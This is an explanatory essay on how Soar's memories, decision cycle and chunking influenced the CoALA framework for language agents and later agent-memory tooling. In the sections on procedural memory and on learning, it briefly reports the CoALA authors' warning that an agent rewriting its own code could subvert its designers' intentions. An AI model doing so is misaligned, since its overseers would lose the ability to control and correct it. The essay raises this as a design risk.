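# The influence of John Laird's Soar on language agent designs such as CoALA

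## How Soar stores knowledge and chooses what to do

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support intelligent behaviour across many tasks. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building it in the early 1980s. It later became the main historical model for CoALA, a framework for language agents that Sumers, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). CoALA takes from Soar the division of memory into working, procedural, semantic and episodic stores, and the repeating loop for choosing the next action.

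A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters that learns from enormous amounts of text how probable each next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the tokens before it. It writes by drawing one token at a time according to those probabilities. A language agent is a system that uses such a model to choose actions in an environment, such as clicking through a website or moving a robot arm. By 2023 researchers were building many of these agents and describing each in its own vocabulary, which made them hard to compare. Sumers and colleagues turned to the older field of cognitive architectures for a common vocabulary.

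According to the notes to the podcast interview *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird*, Laird started working on Soar with Newell and Rosenbloom when he was a doctoral student, and still leads its development as an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan. The first version was an architecture for solving many kinds of problem by many methods. Semantic memory, episodic memory and reinforcement learning came later. Soar is open source and people still use it. Its *Publications* page lists papers from 2026, including a NASA symposium paper on translating Soar models into a form that software can formally check.

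### Rules and memories

A Soar agent stores its know-how as production rules, which are if-then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory. *Part I* of Laird's Soar programming tutorial includes this rule, given here in plain English: if the task is the water-jug puzzle and some jug is not full, propose filling that jug. If two jugs are not full, the rule matches twice and makes two proposals. Another rule later fills a jug if the proposal to fill it is chosen.

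Working memory holds the agent's current percepts, goals and intermediate results, along with whatever it has just fetched from long-term memory. All of this is stored as three-part facts, such as (this jug, contents, 0), linked into a graph. Rules test, add and remove these facts, and the senses add more. Soar has very little built-in format for the facts, so the programmer decides what counts as a jug and what properties a jug has.

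The other three memories are long-term, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how each one works. Procedural memory holds rules, each of which acts when the situation matches it. The agent has no other way to retrieve them. New rules come from the programmer or from Soar's own learning.

Semantic memory holds facts in the same graph form as working memory. To read it, a rule places a cue in a buffer, such as "a room that has a trash can in it", and Soar returns the entire concept that best matches. If several concepts fit, Soar favours those that the agent has used recently or often and those linked to what is already in working memory. If an agent paddling down a river looks up "bank", it will more likely get the riverbank than the financial institution. A programmer can load semantic memory in advance from an existing database such as WordNet, and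 the agent can deliberately write to it at any time. Soar doesn't keep all these facts in working memory because the computation needed to match rules rises steeply as working memory grows.

Episodic memory records the agent's past. At the end of every decision, Soar stores a snapshot of the main contents of working memory, saving only what has changed since the last one. To retrieve an episode, the agent uses a partial description of a whole situation as a cue, and Soar returns the best match, with a bias toward recent episodes. The agent can then step forward or backward through neighbouring episodes to replay what happened. Retrieving old episodes gets slower as the record grows.

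In an exercise that uses nearly all of this, Laird asks people to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down, and say when they last saw that person's sister. A Soar agent rotates the word in a separate module for spatial and visual reasoning, which gives MOM. It then finds the mother's sister in semantic memory and the last meeting with her in episodic memory. A rule in procedural memory starts each retrieval.

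### The decision cycle

A Soar agent chooses between operators, which are internal or external actions such as adding two numbers, fetching a memory or turning a robot to the left. Rules propose, compare and carry out these operators. Many rule-based systems pick and run one rule per cycle, so a single rule permanently ties an action to the reasons for taking it. Soar puts the reasons and the action in separate rules, fires all the matching rules in parallel, and makes its decision after they have all supplied their knowledge.

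Each decision cycle begins with input, when new sensory data enters working memory along with anything retrieved from semantic or episodic memory.

Then rules fire in waves. Some elaborate the situation. For example, a robot might have a rule that marks any object within eight inches as close enough to pick up, so that no other rule has to test the distance. Other rules propose operators, and others compare the proposals by creating preferences, such as that one operator is better than another, that one is the best available, or that one should be rejected. One wave can set off another, and the phase ends only when no rule has a new match. Soar keeps the results of these rules only while the rules still match. If a rule proposes driving forward because the path is clear, and something then rolls into the way, the rule no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal.

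Soar then selects an operator using a fixed procedure, the same for every agent, which the Soar manual breaks into eight steps. If a rule has marked an operator as required, the procedure selects it. Otherwise, it collects the acceptable candidates, removes the prohibited and then the rejected ones, removes any that are worse than another candidate, keeps only the "best" if there are any, and removes the "worst" if anything else remains. Finally, it checks whether rules have declared the remaining candidates interchangeable. If so, it picks among them at random or by their numeric preferences. Because the procedure compares candidates with each other before it looks for the "best", an operator that is "better" than a "best" one beats it, which the manual describes as counterintuitive.

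Once Soar has selected an operator, the rules for applying it match and fire. Their changes to working memory persist after the rules stop matching, because otherwise the agent would undo each step as soon as it took it. The output phase then sends any commands to the motors or other modules, and the cycle returns to input. Laird says real-time behaviour requires a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds and reports that Soar achieves this with millions of items in long-term memory.

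Soar's rules, called productions, don't compete or match by degree, since a rule's conditions either hold or they don't. The CoALA paper blurs this a little in its main text, where Sumers and colleagues describe Soar as evaluating its productions and applying "the one that matches best". A footnote is closer to how Soar works, because it separates operators from the rules that propose, evaluate and execute them.

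### Impasses and learning

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine what to do next. This happens when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences contradict each other or leave several operators tied, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. Soar responds by opening a substate, a new workspace linked to the one above it, where the same decision cycle runs on the problem of resolving the impasse. The agent can plan there, search its memories or ask a person for help. If it reaches another impasse, Soar opens a further substate underneath.

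Soar uses substates to carry out large actions. If a robot selects "fetch" and no rule implements fetching directly, it reaches an impasse, and in the substate it works through smaller operators: remember this location, find the object, go to it, pick it up, and return. A change in the world can also end an impasse. In Laird's example, an agent can't decide which of several blocks to move. If somebody takes away all but one, only one proposal is left, so the agent selects it and Soar discards the substate.

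Reasoning in a substate is slow, so Soar saves the results as new rules, a process called chunking. When a substate produces a result for the state above, Soar traces back through the rule firings that led to it and collects every fact from the upper state that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The rule is available at once, and the next time its conditions hold, it fires in a single step and the impasse does not arise. Storing the result of slow reasoning in a form that can be reused immediately is known more generally as knowledge compilation.

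How general the new rule is depends on what the old rules tested. Recent versions of Soar learn much more general rules than earlier ones. In an example from *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, the same arithmetic agent learns 1,263 rules under version 9.4 and eight under version 9.6, because the later rules contain variables where the earlier ones had particular digits.

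Chunking also preserves mistakes. In *Part V* of the Soar tutorial, on planning, Laird works through the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank of a river. The agent looks ahead, finds that sending one missionary across alone fails, and learns a rule against sending one missionary. The original rules never tested whether a cannibal was crossing too, so the new rule doesn't either, and it blocks a move that the solution needs. The programmer has to repair the original rules. When Laird adds a rule of thumb for judging positions, the agent solves the puzzle faster with chunking off but does worse with it on, because chunking turns the bad guesses into rules along with the good ones.

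Reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward, handles choices that reasoning doesn't settle. Some rules attach a number to an operator, an estimate of the future reward from choosing it in the present situation. Write Q(s, o) for the sum of those numbers for operator *o* in situation *s*. The agent applies *o*, receives reward *r*, and selects its next operator *o′* in the new situation *s′*. In one of the two standard methods that Soar supports, SARSA, the estimate then moves part of the way toward what has just happened:

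Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Numeric preferences affect the choice only where the other preferences leave it open. A programmer can therefore give a robot firm rules against collisions from the start and let it learn by trial and error how fast to approach a cup. Soar doesn't form chunks from substate decisions that relied on numeric preferences, because those decisions might come out differently next time.

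Chunking, the tuning of numeric preferences and the recording of episodes all happen without the agent deciding to learn. Semantic memory has no automatic learning as of Laird's 2022 account, so the agent has to choose to store a fact. Chunking is off by default, so the programmer has to turn it on before it runs automatically.

### Two jugs and one gallon

The water-jug puzzle has been with Soar's developers from the start. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, take their definition of it from a 1983 paper by Laird and Newell. One jug holds five gallons and the other three, neither has markings, and there is a well with unlimited water. The agent can fill a jug, empty it, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. It must end with one gallon in the smaller jug. The shortest solution takes four moves:

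| In the 5-gallon jug | In the 3-gallon jug | Operators that the rules propose | Move to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fill 5; fill 3 | fill 3 |
| 0 | 3 | fill 5; empty 3; pour 3 into 5 | pour 3 into 5 |
| 3 | 0 | fill 5; fill 3; empty 5; pour 5 into 3 | fill 3 |
| 3 | 3 | fill 5; empty 5; empty 3; pour 3 into 5 | pour 3 into 5 |
| 5 | 1 | (goal reached) | |

There are only sixteen possible states, but an agent that picks moves at random moves around among them for a long time. Even with rules against undoing the previous move, Laird's test agent averaged 108 decisions over ten runs.

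If Soar is no longer allowed to pick at random, it reaches a tie at the first step, because the filling rule has proposed two operators and no preference separates them. In a substate, the agent evaluates the two operators by trying each on a copy of the jugs, so that the real state doesn't change. Filling the small jug gives 0 and 3, which is neither success nor failure, so the agent continues the simulation from there and reaches another tie, which requires a further substate to resolve. Any move that recreates a situation from higher up the stack counts as a failure, which keeps the search from looping.

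Suppose the search follows the route in the table down to the fourth tie, where each jug holds three gallons. Emptying either jug recreates an earlier situation, so both of those operators get a "reject" preference if the agent tries them. Pouring the small jug into the large one fills the large jug's last two gallons of space and leaves one gallon in the small jug, which is the goal. The agent records a success, and Soar's general-purpose selection rules turn it into a "best" preference for pouring, which resolves the tie.

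Chunking stores the lesson as a rule, which in English would be roughly "if the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, both jugs contain three gallons, and pouring the small jug into the large one is proposed, then prefer that operator as best." When the agent actually reaches this state, the rule lets it pour immediately. Without the rule, the agent would forget what it found as soon as the substate closed, and would have to find the solution again at each level as it backed out of the stack. Chunking creates rules from the earlier ties in the same way, but these rules may not give the shortest route. The puzzle has a second solution, ten moves long, that begins by filling the large jug, and if the search finds that one first, its moves get "best" preferences too.

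### Why such systems lost ground

Cognitive architectures have been used in psychology, robotics, military simulation and tutoring software, but they have become less popular among AI researchers over the past few decades. Sumers and colleagues attribute this decline to the systems needing many rules specified in advance and working only in domains that logical predicates could describe.

The water jug puzzle illustrates both complaints on a small scale. Laird's tutorial agent needs eleven hand-written rules to set up the puzzle, make legal moves and detect that it has finished, and more to choose moves well. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated US military aircraft in training exercises in the 1990s and is still the largest Soar system, has over 8,000 rules. The puzzle is also easy to describe in logic, because only each jug's volume and the amount of water in it matter. For a kitchen or a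 conversation, somebody has to decide which objects and properties to represent before any rule can match.

Soar's learning and its spatial-visual module partly answer these objections. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from spoken or written instruction, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles. But Laird concedes that Rosie makes little further progress without close human guidance and can't handle unrestricted language. In the same 2022 review, he scores Soar "no" on common-sense knowledge and says he most feels the lack of an agent's ability to build on a small amount of innate knowledge until it is competent across many tasks. Sumers and colleagues saw large language models as a way around both problems, because the models work on arbitrary text and have already learned from the internet a vast range of likely continuations that nobody had to write down as rules.

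## How CoALA adapts Soar's production rules and memories

Sumers and colleagues justify borrowing from Soar with an analogy: a language model behaves like a very large set of production rules. They start from the oldest kind of production, which worked on strings of symbols. In 1943 the logician Emil Post proposed describing logical systems by rules that turn one string into another. Such a rule has the form

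XYZ → XWZ

and lets anyone who has the string XYZ replace the Y in the middle with W.

A set of these rules determines which strings can be reached from a starting string, but not which rule to apply next. The system needs control flow, such as an order of priority, to choose the next rule. Sumers and colleagues give an example that divides a number by five, using tally strokes and three rules in order of priority. The first rule replaces an asterisk and the five strokes after it with one stroke and an asterisk. The second stops the process if the string contains an asterisk. The third puts an asterisk at the front. With eleven strokes, only the third rule applies at first. The first rule then applies twice, which leaves two strokes, an asterisk and one stroke. The second rule then stops the process, and the answer is two, remainder one. If the third rule had top priority, the process would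 add asterisks forever.

Allen Newell later replaced the strings with conditions on an agent's goals and surroundings, and Soar uses rules of this kind. An example is "if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace".

Sumers and colleagues treat a language model as a probabilistic production system that, like early production systems, operates on strings. Given a prompt X, the model appends a continuation Y, which they write as the production X → X Y. Many continuations are possible, so the model assigns each one a probability, P(Y | X), and the program samples one.

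Anything a programmer does to the prompt before or between calls also rewrites the string, so prompting methods become sequences of productions. Here Q is a question, A an answer, O a retrieved passage and C a critique:

| Prompting method | Sequence of productions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Q → Q A | The model answers the bare question |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Q → Q O → Q O A | A search adds a passage from Wikipedia, then the model answers |
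| Self-critique | Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A | The model answers, criticises its answer, and answers again |

Each row is a fixed algorithm, like the one for dividing by five. AI researchers found that productions needed more elaborate control before they could run an agent that senses and acts, so they built cognitive architectures to provide it. Sumers and colleagues argue from this precedent that the same controls might turn language models into agents.

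### Where the analogy breaks down

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback of using a language model in place of production rules. A person can read a production rule, but a language model consists of billions of parameters that nobody can interpret, and its output varies from one sample to the next. Only the variation is easy to remove. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write code for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most probable token each time, but the code still tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow. A Soar programmer would look for the rule responsible and correct its conditions. Wang and colleagues had no such rule to correct, so they ran the code and fed the error messages back to GPT-4.

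A Soar rule also does nothing when its conditions fail, whereas a model returns some continuation to any prompt, sensible or not.

The analogy also rests on CoALA's loose description of Soar as applying the production that "matches best". Laird states that Soar's rules, which all fire if they match, are "not themselves alternative actions". A model's possible continuations are alternatives, since the program receives only one of them. Their closest equivalent in Soar is therefore a set of proposed operators. CoALA's footnote on operators doesn't fully correct this, because it counts operators as a type of production, while in Soar an operator is a structure that rules build in working memory.

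Sumers and colleagues' summary describes the wrong level of Soar, but this does little harm to CoALA's design. A CoALA agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them and selects one, as Soar does with operators, so the design copies the right level. The argument from shared ancestry is weaker, though, because if the borrowed part is a procedure for choosing among proposed actions, it would work with any component that can propose them, and it matters little whether that component descends from string rewriting.

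Replacing production rules with a language model makes the effect of a change harder to predict. In Soar, a programmer can add one rule that rejects a dangerous operator, and the fixed selection procedure makes it predictable how that rule will combine with all the existing ones. The nearest equivalent in a language agent is adding a sentence to the prompt. That sentence changes P(Y | X), but nobody can work out by how much without running the model.

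Code is readable but brittle in situations its designer didn't foresee, while model weights are hard to interpret but more flexible. Sumers and colleagues therefore recommend using code sparingly, for general algorithms that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a tree search that makes the agent look several steps ahead. The model replaces the hand-written rules about the task itself.

### The four memories

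A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory has to live in the program around it. CoALA organises that program with Soar's four memories, but changes what goes in them:

| Memory | Soar: contents | Soar: who writes | CoALA: contents | CoALA: who writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Graph of three-part facts | Rules, senses, retrievals | Variables, mostly text | Model output, observations, retrievals |
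| Procedural | If-then rules | Programmer; chunking | Model weights and program code | Training; programmer; sometimes the agent |
| Semantic | Graph of facts | Programmer; agent, deliberately | Knowledge about the world and the agent, usually text | Programmer; agent, deliberately |
| Episodic | Snapshots of working memory | Soar, automatically | Event logs, past attempts, input-output examples | Agent, deliberately |

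In CoALA, **working memory** is a data structure that persists across calls to the language model. It differs from the context window, which is the text a model can take in during one call. For each call, the program inserts some of the variables in working memory into a prompt template. It then parses the model's reply into new variables, such as the name of an action and its arguments, and stores those in working memory. Sumers and colleagues use the example of a shopping assistant whose working memory tracks the state of the dialogue. One call might include only the customer's latest message and two earlier purchases, while everything else remains stored for later calls.

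In CoALA, as in Soar, the other components communicate through working memory. Soar matches its rules against everything in working memory, so any fact there can affect the next decision. In CoALA, the language model can use only the facts that the prompt template includes, so if the programmer forgets to include a customer's shoe size, the model chooses shoes without it.

Switching to text addresses one of the old complaints about Soar, since nobody has to choose in advance which objects and properties to represent. However, the program can no longer test for an exact fact and must rely on the language model to read the text correctly.

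**Procedural memory** in CoALA has two parts: the knowledge implicit in the model's weights, and the agent's code. The code includes the procedures for carrying out actions and for making decisions. In Soar, the decision procedure is part of the fixed architecture, not procedural memory. A CoALA agent allowed to rewrite its procedural memory could in principle change how it makes decisions. Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to this memory is much riskier than writing to the others, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

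Counting the weights as procedural memory is also a little awkward, because procedural memory is for know-how and the weights hold many facts. A model can name the capital of France, for example, without consulting any semantic memory.

In CoALA, semantic memory can be a ready-made collection of text, such as Wikipedia, or conclusions that the model has drawn and the agent has saved. Soar's semantic memory is a built-in module, so the question of whether it belongs to the agent or the world doesn't come up, but it does for Wikipedia. Sumers and colleagues decide based on who controls the contents. They treat the live site as an external environment because other people can edit it at any time, but count an offline copy that only the agent can change as memory.

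CoALA defines episodic memory more loosely than Soar does. Besides snapshots like Soar's, it includes event logs, records of past games, and worked examples to paste into a prompt. The agent doesn't have to be able to replay any of them in order.

In CoALA's shopping assistant example, semantic memory holds the items for sale, episodic memory holds each customer's past purchases and conversations, and procedural memory holds the functions that query both. The agent can read all three but can write only to episodic memory, because it should not change the inventory or its own code.

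### Generative Agents and Voyager

Sumers and colleagues apply their framework to five existing agents. Only two of them, Generative Agents and Voyager, can write to long-term memory, and both came out before CoALA. None of the five has all three kinds of long-term memory.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated small town with 25 characters that ChatGPT controls. Each character has a memory stream, a single list of sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", each with the time of its creation and of its last retrieval. The stream soon outgrows the context window, so the program ranks the memories by a score:

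score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for each hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved. A memory keeps 89 percent of its recency value after a day without retrieval and 43 percent after a week. For importance, the model rates each new memory from 1 to 10; cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking a crush on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. The program rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1, sets every α to 1, and puts the top-ranked memories into the prompt. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based agent memories still use this scheme.

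The agents also draw conclusions from what they remember, which Park and colleagues call reflections. The process starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the latest 100 memories, and the model generates three questions about them. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model generates insights that cite the memories supporting them. When a student called Klaus is asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picks the dormitory neighbour he runs into most often if he has no reflections, but picks Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he has them.

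Sumers and colleagues interpret the observations as episodic memory and the reflections as semantic memory. Park and colleagues keep both in the same stream, along with the agents' plans, and retrieve all three with the same score. Soar would put observations and reflections in separate stores and retrieve them with different kinds of cue.

Park and colleagues discussed Soar as a predecessor of language agents in April 2023, five months before CoALA appeared. Their survey of earlier work covers Soar, the game-playing Quakebot and the simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar, and cites Laird's 2012 book. They describe these systems' short-term and long-term memories and their cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, but object that the agents could act only through hand-crafted procedures. It is less clear whether Soar shaped their own architecture. They present it as new and don't trace the memory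 stream or its scoring to Soar.

Voyager shows no sign of Soar's influence. Wang and colleagues cite 92 works, none of them about Soar or any other cognitive architecture. Still, their agent has the clearest example of a procedural memory that grows. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The agent runs the program, and GPT-4 has up to four rounds to revise it using the game's feedback and any error messages. If a separate GPT-4 call judges that the task has succeeded, the agent adds the program to a skill library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five skills with the best-fitting descriptions and adds them to the prompt so that GPT-4 can build on them.

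Wang and colleagues tested the library by giving the agent four new tasks in a new world, where it started with an empty inventory. With the library, the agent completed every task in all three attempts, in 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, the agent took 26 to 36 rounds on average and failed one attempt. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had completed none of the tasks without it. AutoGPT then completed three of the four at least once. This supports treating such a library as a separate module, as CoALA does, because the skills were useful even outside the agent that wrote them.

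A skill is still quite unlike a Soar rule, which specifies the conditions for its use and fires when they are met. A skill has only a description, so a similarity search can return one that seems to fit the situation but won't work in it.

### Who uses the division now

The split into semantic, episodic and procedural memory has since become common in software for building agents, usually with credit to CoALA. LangChain, a company that makes open-source tools for building agents, has done the most to popularise it. Sumers and colleagues thank LangChain's Harrison Chase for proofreading and feedback. In LangChain's October 2024 post *Memory for agents*, the author calls CoALA "my favorite" attempt to map human memory types onto agents. Chase also teaches the three types in *Long-Term Agentic Memory With LangGraph*, an online course for developers in which students build an email assistant.

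Developers who read LangChain's pages on memory are learning part of Soar's scheme under CoALA's name. The company's current documentation, *Memory overview*, credits CoALA and human psychology and never mentions Soar. But it says that facts go into semantic memory and experiences into episodic memory, which comes almost word for word from the paragraph of the CoALA paper where Sumers and colleagues explain how Soar learns. The 2024 post gives CoALA's definition of episodic memory as sequences of the agent's past actions, which is close to how Sumers and colleagues describe Soar's episodic memory and narrower than their definition for language agents.

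In LangChain's version, semantic memory usually holds facts about the user, and episodic memory holds past examples to include in the prompt. Procedural memory consists of the agent's weights, code and prompt. Agents rewrite the prompt most often, since few change their weights or code.

Researchers in 2026 disagree about where CoALA's division of memory comes from. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) credits CoALA with adapting it from Soar and ACT-R, another cognitive architecture. *ElephantBroker* (2026), on a memory system for agents, says that Soar and ACT-R introduced it. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory and traces its categories to the psychologist Endel Tulving. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also cites psychologists for the distinction and doesn't mention Soar.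 The fullest history is in *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), and it helps reconcile the other accounts. Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory in 1972, Soar later implemented them as separate stores, and CoALA applied that design to language agents. Laird cites Tulving on episodic memory, so *ElephantBroker* gives Soar too much credit, but leaving Soar out omits CoALA's direct source.

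Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, argue that terms such as "declarative" and "episodic" have multiplied until they obscure the subject, so they sort memories into factual, experiential and working instead. Experiential memory covers whatever an agent learns from doing tasks, so it would include both a log of past attempts and a library like Voyager's. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the four types but finds that most agents blend at least two of them.

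Ding and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that language agents adopted Soar's names for the memories but not the separation between them. In Soar, rules, facts and episodes have different forms, and the architecture handles each differently. Many language agents store all three as text in one database with different tags, so a lesson about procedure can overwrite a fact. LangChain, for example, saves long-term memories of every type as documents in a common store. Ding and colleagues probably overstate Soar's safety, because a Soar rule can write to semantic memory at any time, and a bad rule can store a false fact. But Soar records episodes automatically, and the agent can't mistake an episode for a rule. *The Missing Knowledge Layer* similarly criticizes CoALA for having no separate policies for how memories of facts and experiences should age. A newer finding should replace an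 outdated fact, while the memory of yesterday's conversation should fade unless it turns out to matter.

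## How CoALA adapts Soar's decision cycle and learning

CoALA also takes from Soar a loop that proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Sumers and colleagues sort the agent's actions in this loop into four kinds. Grounding actions affect the outside world, for example by moving a robot, sending a message or calling a web service. The other three are internal. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the language model to derive new contents for working memory from what is already there, and learning writes to long-term memory.

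Each cycle has a planning stage and an execution stage. During planning, the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose candidate actions, evaluate them and select one. It then executes the selected action, which is always a grounding or a learning action. The agent may then receive an observation from the environment, and the cycle starts again.

| Step | Soar | CoALA |
|---|---|---|
| Take in information | Input phase adds facts to working memory | Code turns observations into text in working memory |
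| Propose | Every matching proposal rule fires | The model generates one or more actions, or code lists them all |
| Evaluate | Rules create preferences | Heuristics, learned values or the model give each action a value |
| Select | One fixed procedure for all agents | The designer chooses a method, such as highest value or majority vote |
| Execute | Application rules fire | Code carries out a grounding or learning action |
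| If nothing wins | Impasse and substate | The agent may reject all candidates and propose again |

The main difference between the two cycles is how much work each can include. In Soar, retrieving a memory is an operator, so it takes up a decision. CoALA allows any number of retrievals and reasoning steps before the agent selects an action. Laird gives multiple retrievals and the simulation of hypothetical situations as examples of work that can be done in a Soar substate but not in a single decision. CoALA's planning stage therefore does much of what a substate does in Soar. But a Soar agent opens a substate only when its rules don't determine what to do next, whereas a CoALA agent's code determines how much it plans.

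Planning can be wasteful, since calls to a language model are slow and expensive. Sumers and colleagues note that most agents search to a fixed depth, and they recommend finding ways to estimate whether more planning is worth the time and money. Soar's impasses already provide a crude test of this kind.

### From preferences to scores

A Soar agent compares operators using preferences that its rules create. A CoALA agent instead gives each candidate action a value. That value can come from a heuristic written by a programmer, the probability the language model assigns to the action's text, or a separate network that learns from experience how well each action tends to turn out. The agent can also prompt the language model to evaluate the action, perhaps after predicting its outcome.

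The agent can then take the action with the highest value, or it can sample, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. The usual formula for sampling is the softmax, which gives action *a* with value *v(a)* the probability

P(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

where the sum runs over all the candidates *b*. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent picks the first about 73 percent of the time. With majority voting, the program asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

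These methods spare the programmer from writing preference rules for each task, but they lose Soar's hard limits. Soar never selects a prohibited operator, whatever other preferences favor it, whereas a high score for usefulness can outweigh a low score for safety. Designers can restore the hard limit by filtering the list of actions in code. Sumers and colleagues mention agents that strip operating-system commands out of generated Python, and describe such measures as task-specific. They also acknowledge that models are often overconfident and hallucinate when they evaluate their own work.

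### SayCan, ReAct and Tree of Thoughts

Sumers and colleagues use the loop to describe existing agents, including some of their own. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, responds to requests such as one for a drink and a snack after a workout. It has a fixed list of 551 skills, including "find the apple" and "go to the table". It proposes every skill every time, so the choice depends entirely on evaluation, which combines the language model's estimate of how useful a skill would be with a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out in its current situation. SayCan doesn't reason in words, retrieve memories or learn while it runs.

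In ReAct (2022), the model writes out its reasoning about the situation, which may include a new plan, and then produces one action, such as a Wikipedia search. Because there is only one proposal, there is nothing to evaluate or select. The agent carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next.

Tree of Thoughts (2023) has all three steps. It solves self-contained problems such as the game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one "thought" might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model proposes several such thoughts and judges how promising each is, and a search algorithm decides which to extend. From 4, 4 and 10, the agent might try 10 − 4 = 6 and then finish with 4 × 6 = 24. If a branch fails, the algorithm can back up and try another. The agent's only external action is submitting the answer.

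This is close to what a Soar agent does when it looks ahead in the water-jug puzzle. However, Tree of Thoughts searches whether or not the choice is difficult. It also has no long-term memory, so it would have to repeat the search if given the same four numbers again, whereas a Soar agent with chunking turned on could use a rule it learned from the first search.

Of the five agents in Sumers and colleagues' table, only Tree of Thoughts evaluates and selects among its own proposals. ReAct, Voyager and Generative Agents just propose. Sumers and colleagues conclude that language agents have "just scratched the surface" of deliberate decision-making.

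None of this is evidence that Soar influenced the agents. CoALA makes every step of the loop optional, so almost any program that calls a model and then acts can be described in its terms. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) distinguish between documented descent from an older architecture and resemblance with no evidence of transfer, and they give CoALA as an example of the first. Describing ReAct in CoALA's terms afterwards doesn't show that ReAct has the same ancestry.

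### Designing a retail assistant

The shopping assistant is the CoALA paper's only example of using the framework to design an agent from the start. Sumers and colleagues take as given that the assistant can talk to the customer or return search results as its external actions. The designer then makes three decisions.

The first two design choices are which memories the assistant has and which long-term ones it may write to, here only the customer histories. The third is the decision procedure. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the assistant should look up the customer's history before searching, to infer what the customer is likely to want, and then reason explicitly about whether the results would satisfy that intent before showing them. Suppose a customer asks for "something for wet trails". The assistant retrieves a note that the customer returned a pair of heavy boots last year, infers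 that light waterproof shoes are probably a better choice, and runs a search. If the results are mostly boots, it rejects them and searches again. Otherwise it shows them, and the customer's reply becomes the next observation. When the conversation ends, the assistant stores a summary of it.

The example shows that the framework is useful because it makes the designer ask early on whether the agent should be able to edit the inventory. But the framework leaves most of the engineering open, such as how the model should judge whether results match an intent, or how many times to search before giving up. The example is also a thought experiment, with no implementation to compare against a simpler assistant.

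### Learning as a choice

In CoALA, learning is an action the agent selects, just as grounding is. The agent might store a record of what just happened, or a conclusion such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", an example from the agent Reflexion. It might also fine-tune its language model on successful attempts, or change its own code.

In Soar, an agent must store facts in semantic memory deliberately, but its other learning is automatic. CoALA in effect makes all learning deliberate.

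An agent that chooses when to learn can wait for a convenient moment and avoid filling its memory with trivia, but it has to recognise what will matter later. Sumers and colleagues admit that most existing agents instead learn on a fixed schedule. Their own retail assistant does too, always saving its summary at the end of the conversation.

Changes to an agent's procedures carry the most risk, because they can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. When the CoALA paper came out, researchers had built agents that improved their prompts or added new skills, but Sumers and colleagues knew of none that learned new procedures for learning or decision-making. Fan and Lan, whose review covers work up to July 2026, describe systems such as ADAS and AFlow that use test results to search for better agent code at design time. None of the systems they review lets an agent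 diagnose a fault in its planner and replace the planner during a task.

In Soar, chunking can add a bad rule, but it can't change how the architecture weighs that rule against the others.

### Impasses and chunking

CoALA doesn't include Soar's impasses. Sumers and colleagues mention them once, in a footnote on how Soar works. The closest feature in CoALA's decision loop is the option to reject all the candidate actions and propose again. Unlike a Soar impasse, this doesn't record why the candidates failed or open a separate workspace for solving that problem.

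The omission results partly from replacing rules with a language model. A Soar agent reaches an impasse when its rules visibly fail to produce an answer. A language model nearly always produces one, and numerical scores rarely tie exactly, so an agent can be guessing without anything in the loop showing it. To restore impasses, a designer has to measure the model's uncertainty and decide how much should trigger one. Some agents do this for a single purpose. KnowNo, a robot system, does it to decide when to ask a person for help.

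Chunking has no direct equivalent either, although Sumers and colleagues call Soar's ability to write new rules its most remarkable form of learning. Saving a skill, as Voyager does, keeps the solution but not the exact conditions under which it works. Fine-tuning can make a model faster at a kind of problem, but it changes weights that also affect the model's other behavior.

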